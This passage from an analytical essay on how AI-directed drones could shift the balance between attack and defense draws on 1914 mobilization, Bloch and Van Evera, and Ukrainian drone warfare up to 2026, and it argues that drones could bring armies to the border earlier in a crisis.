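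The law assumes that every aircraft can fire at any enemy, so it favors whichever side gets more machines to the same place. An attacker can choose the place, but a defender can move long-range drones along the front without roads. The Indian Express gives a speed of about 180 kilometers an hour for one Ukrainian model, which could reach a sector 150 kilometers away in 50 minutes. A corps on a good railway took days to make such a move. If AI lets a few people direct many such drones, defenders should gain most, because the attacker's head start shrinks from days to an hour. That depends on defenders knowing where the attack is, having drones in stock, and keeping their launch crews alive. Ukrainian forces attacked 117 Russian launch positions in one day in May 2026.

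Short-range drones don't have this advantage. Their crews have to be near the threatened sector, and they reach it by the same dangerous roads as everyone else.

AI may change warfare less than either camp expects. Daniels concludes that in the near term it may complete an older change, the pairing of long-range sensors with precise weapons, rather than start a new one. Evidence from Ukraine up to 2026 mostly supports him, though judging by the hit rates, that pairing could be much deadlier once AI completes it.

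### Why a strong defense can still leave a crisis dangerous

If AI does turn out to help defenders, wars would be harder to win, but governments decide whether to fight based on what they believe beforehand. Van Evera argues that in 1914 they believed that attackers had the advantage, and they found out they were wrong only after the war had started. Better information had been available in *The Future of War*, by the Polish financier Jan Bloch. *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* credits the book with foreseeing how improved rifles and smokeless powder would upset ideas about fighting, though Bloch was wrong to think that the carnage would make war impossible.

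AI is harder to judge than rifles because an enemy can hide his software, many performance figures come from the companies that sell the products, and a year-old impression may already be out of date. Forecasts from the front are also risky to rely on. In May 2026 a Russian war correspondent quoted by the Kyiv Independent predicted that Russian logistics would collapse "in the coming months" without urgent action. Six months later, UA.News' *Defense forces struck fuel tankers in the Bryansk region* (2026) still reported strikes on fuel trucks and depots, along with a Ukrainian claim of 2,479 Russian casualties in a single day. An army whose supplies had collapsed could hardly have kept up such heavy fighting.

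Beliefs about timing can be as dangerous as beliefs about attack. The Institute for the Study of War describes Ukraine's advantage as temporary and urges Ukraine's partners to help exploit it before Russia adapts. This is sensible advice for a country already at war, but between countries at peace the same reasoning can lead to preventive war. The German staff reasoned this way about Russia's railways, which were improving every year. *Defining Autonomy* encourages a similar view when it compares the first country to build software for directing autonomous forces with the first to build nuclear weapons.

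In 1914 Joffre could leave his reserves in Alsace until he needed them, because the trains would still run. But a government that expects drones to hit its trains and trucks on the first day of a war will want its troops near the border before the war begins. Its neighbor will see them arrive, cannot be sure they are there to defend, and has the same reason to send its own. Each side may also be tempted to destroy the other's drone crews and launch sites first. So drones could bring armies to the border earlier in a crisis, even though they make ground hard to take.

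Better detection works against some of this, since it is harder to launch a surprise attack with an army that everyone can see gathering. But detection helps only if leaders have time to interpret what they see. An exploratory RAND study found that the speed of machine decisions could lead to unintended escalation.

Faster planning could also give leaders more choices. Software that could write a new timetable overnight would have removed the younger Moltke's argument against sending the army east in August 1914. It would not have changed his mind about where to attack, and the Kaiser would still have needed the confidence to overrule him.
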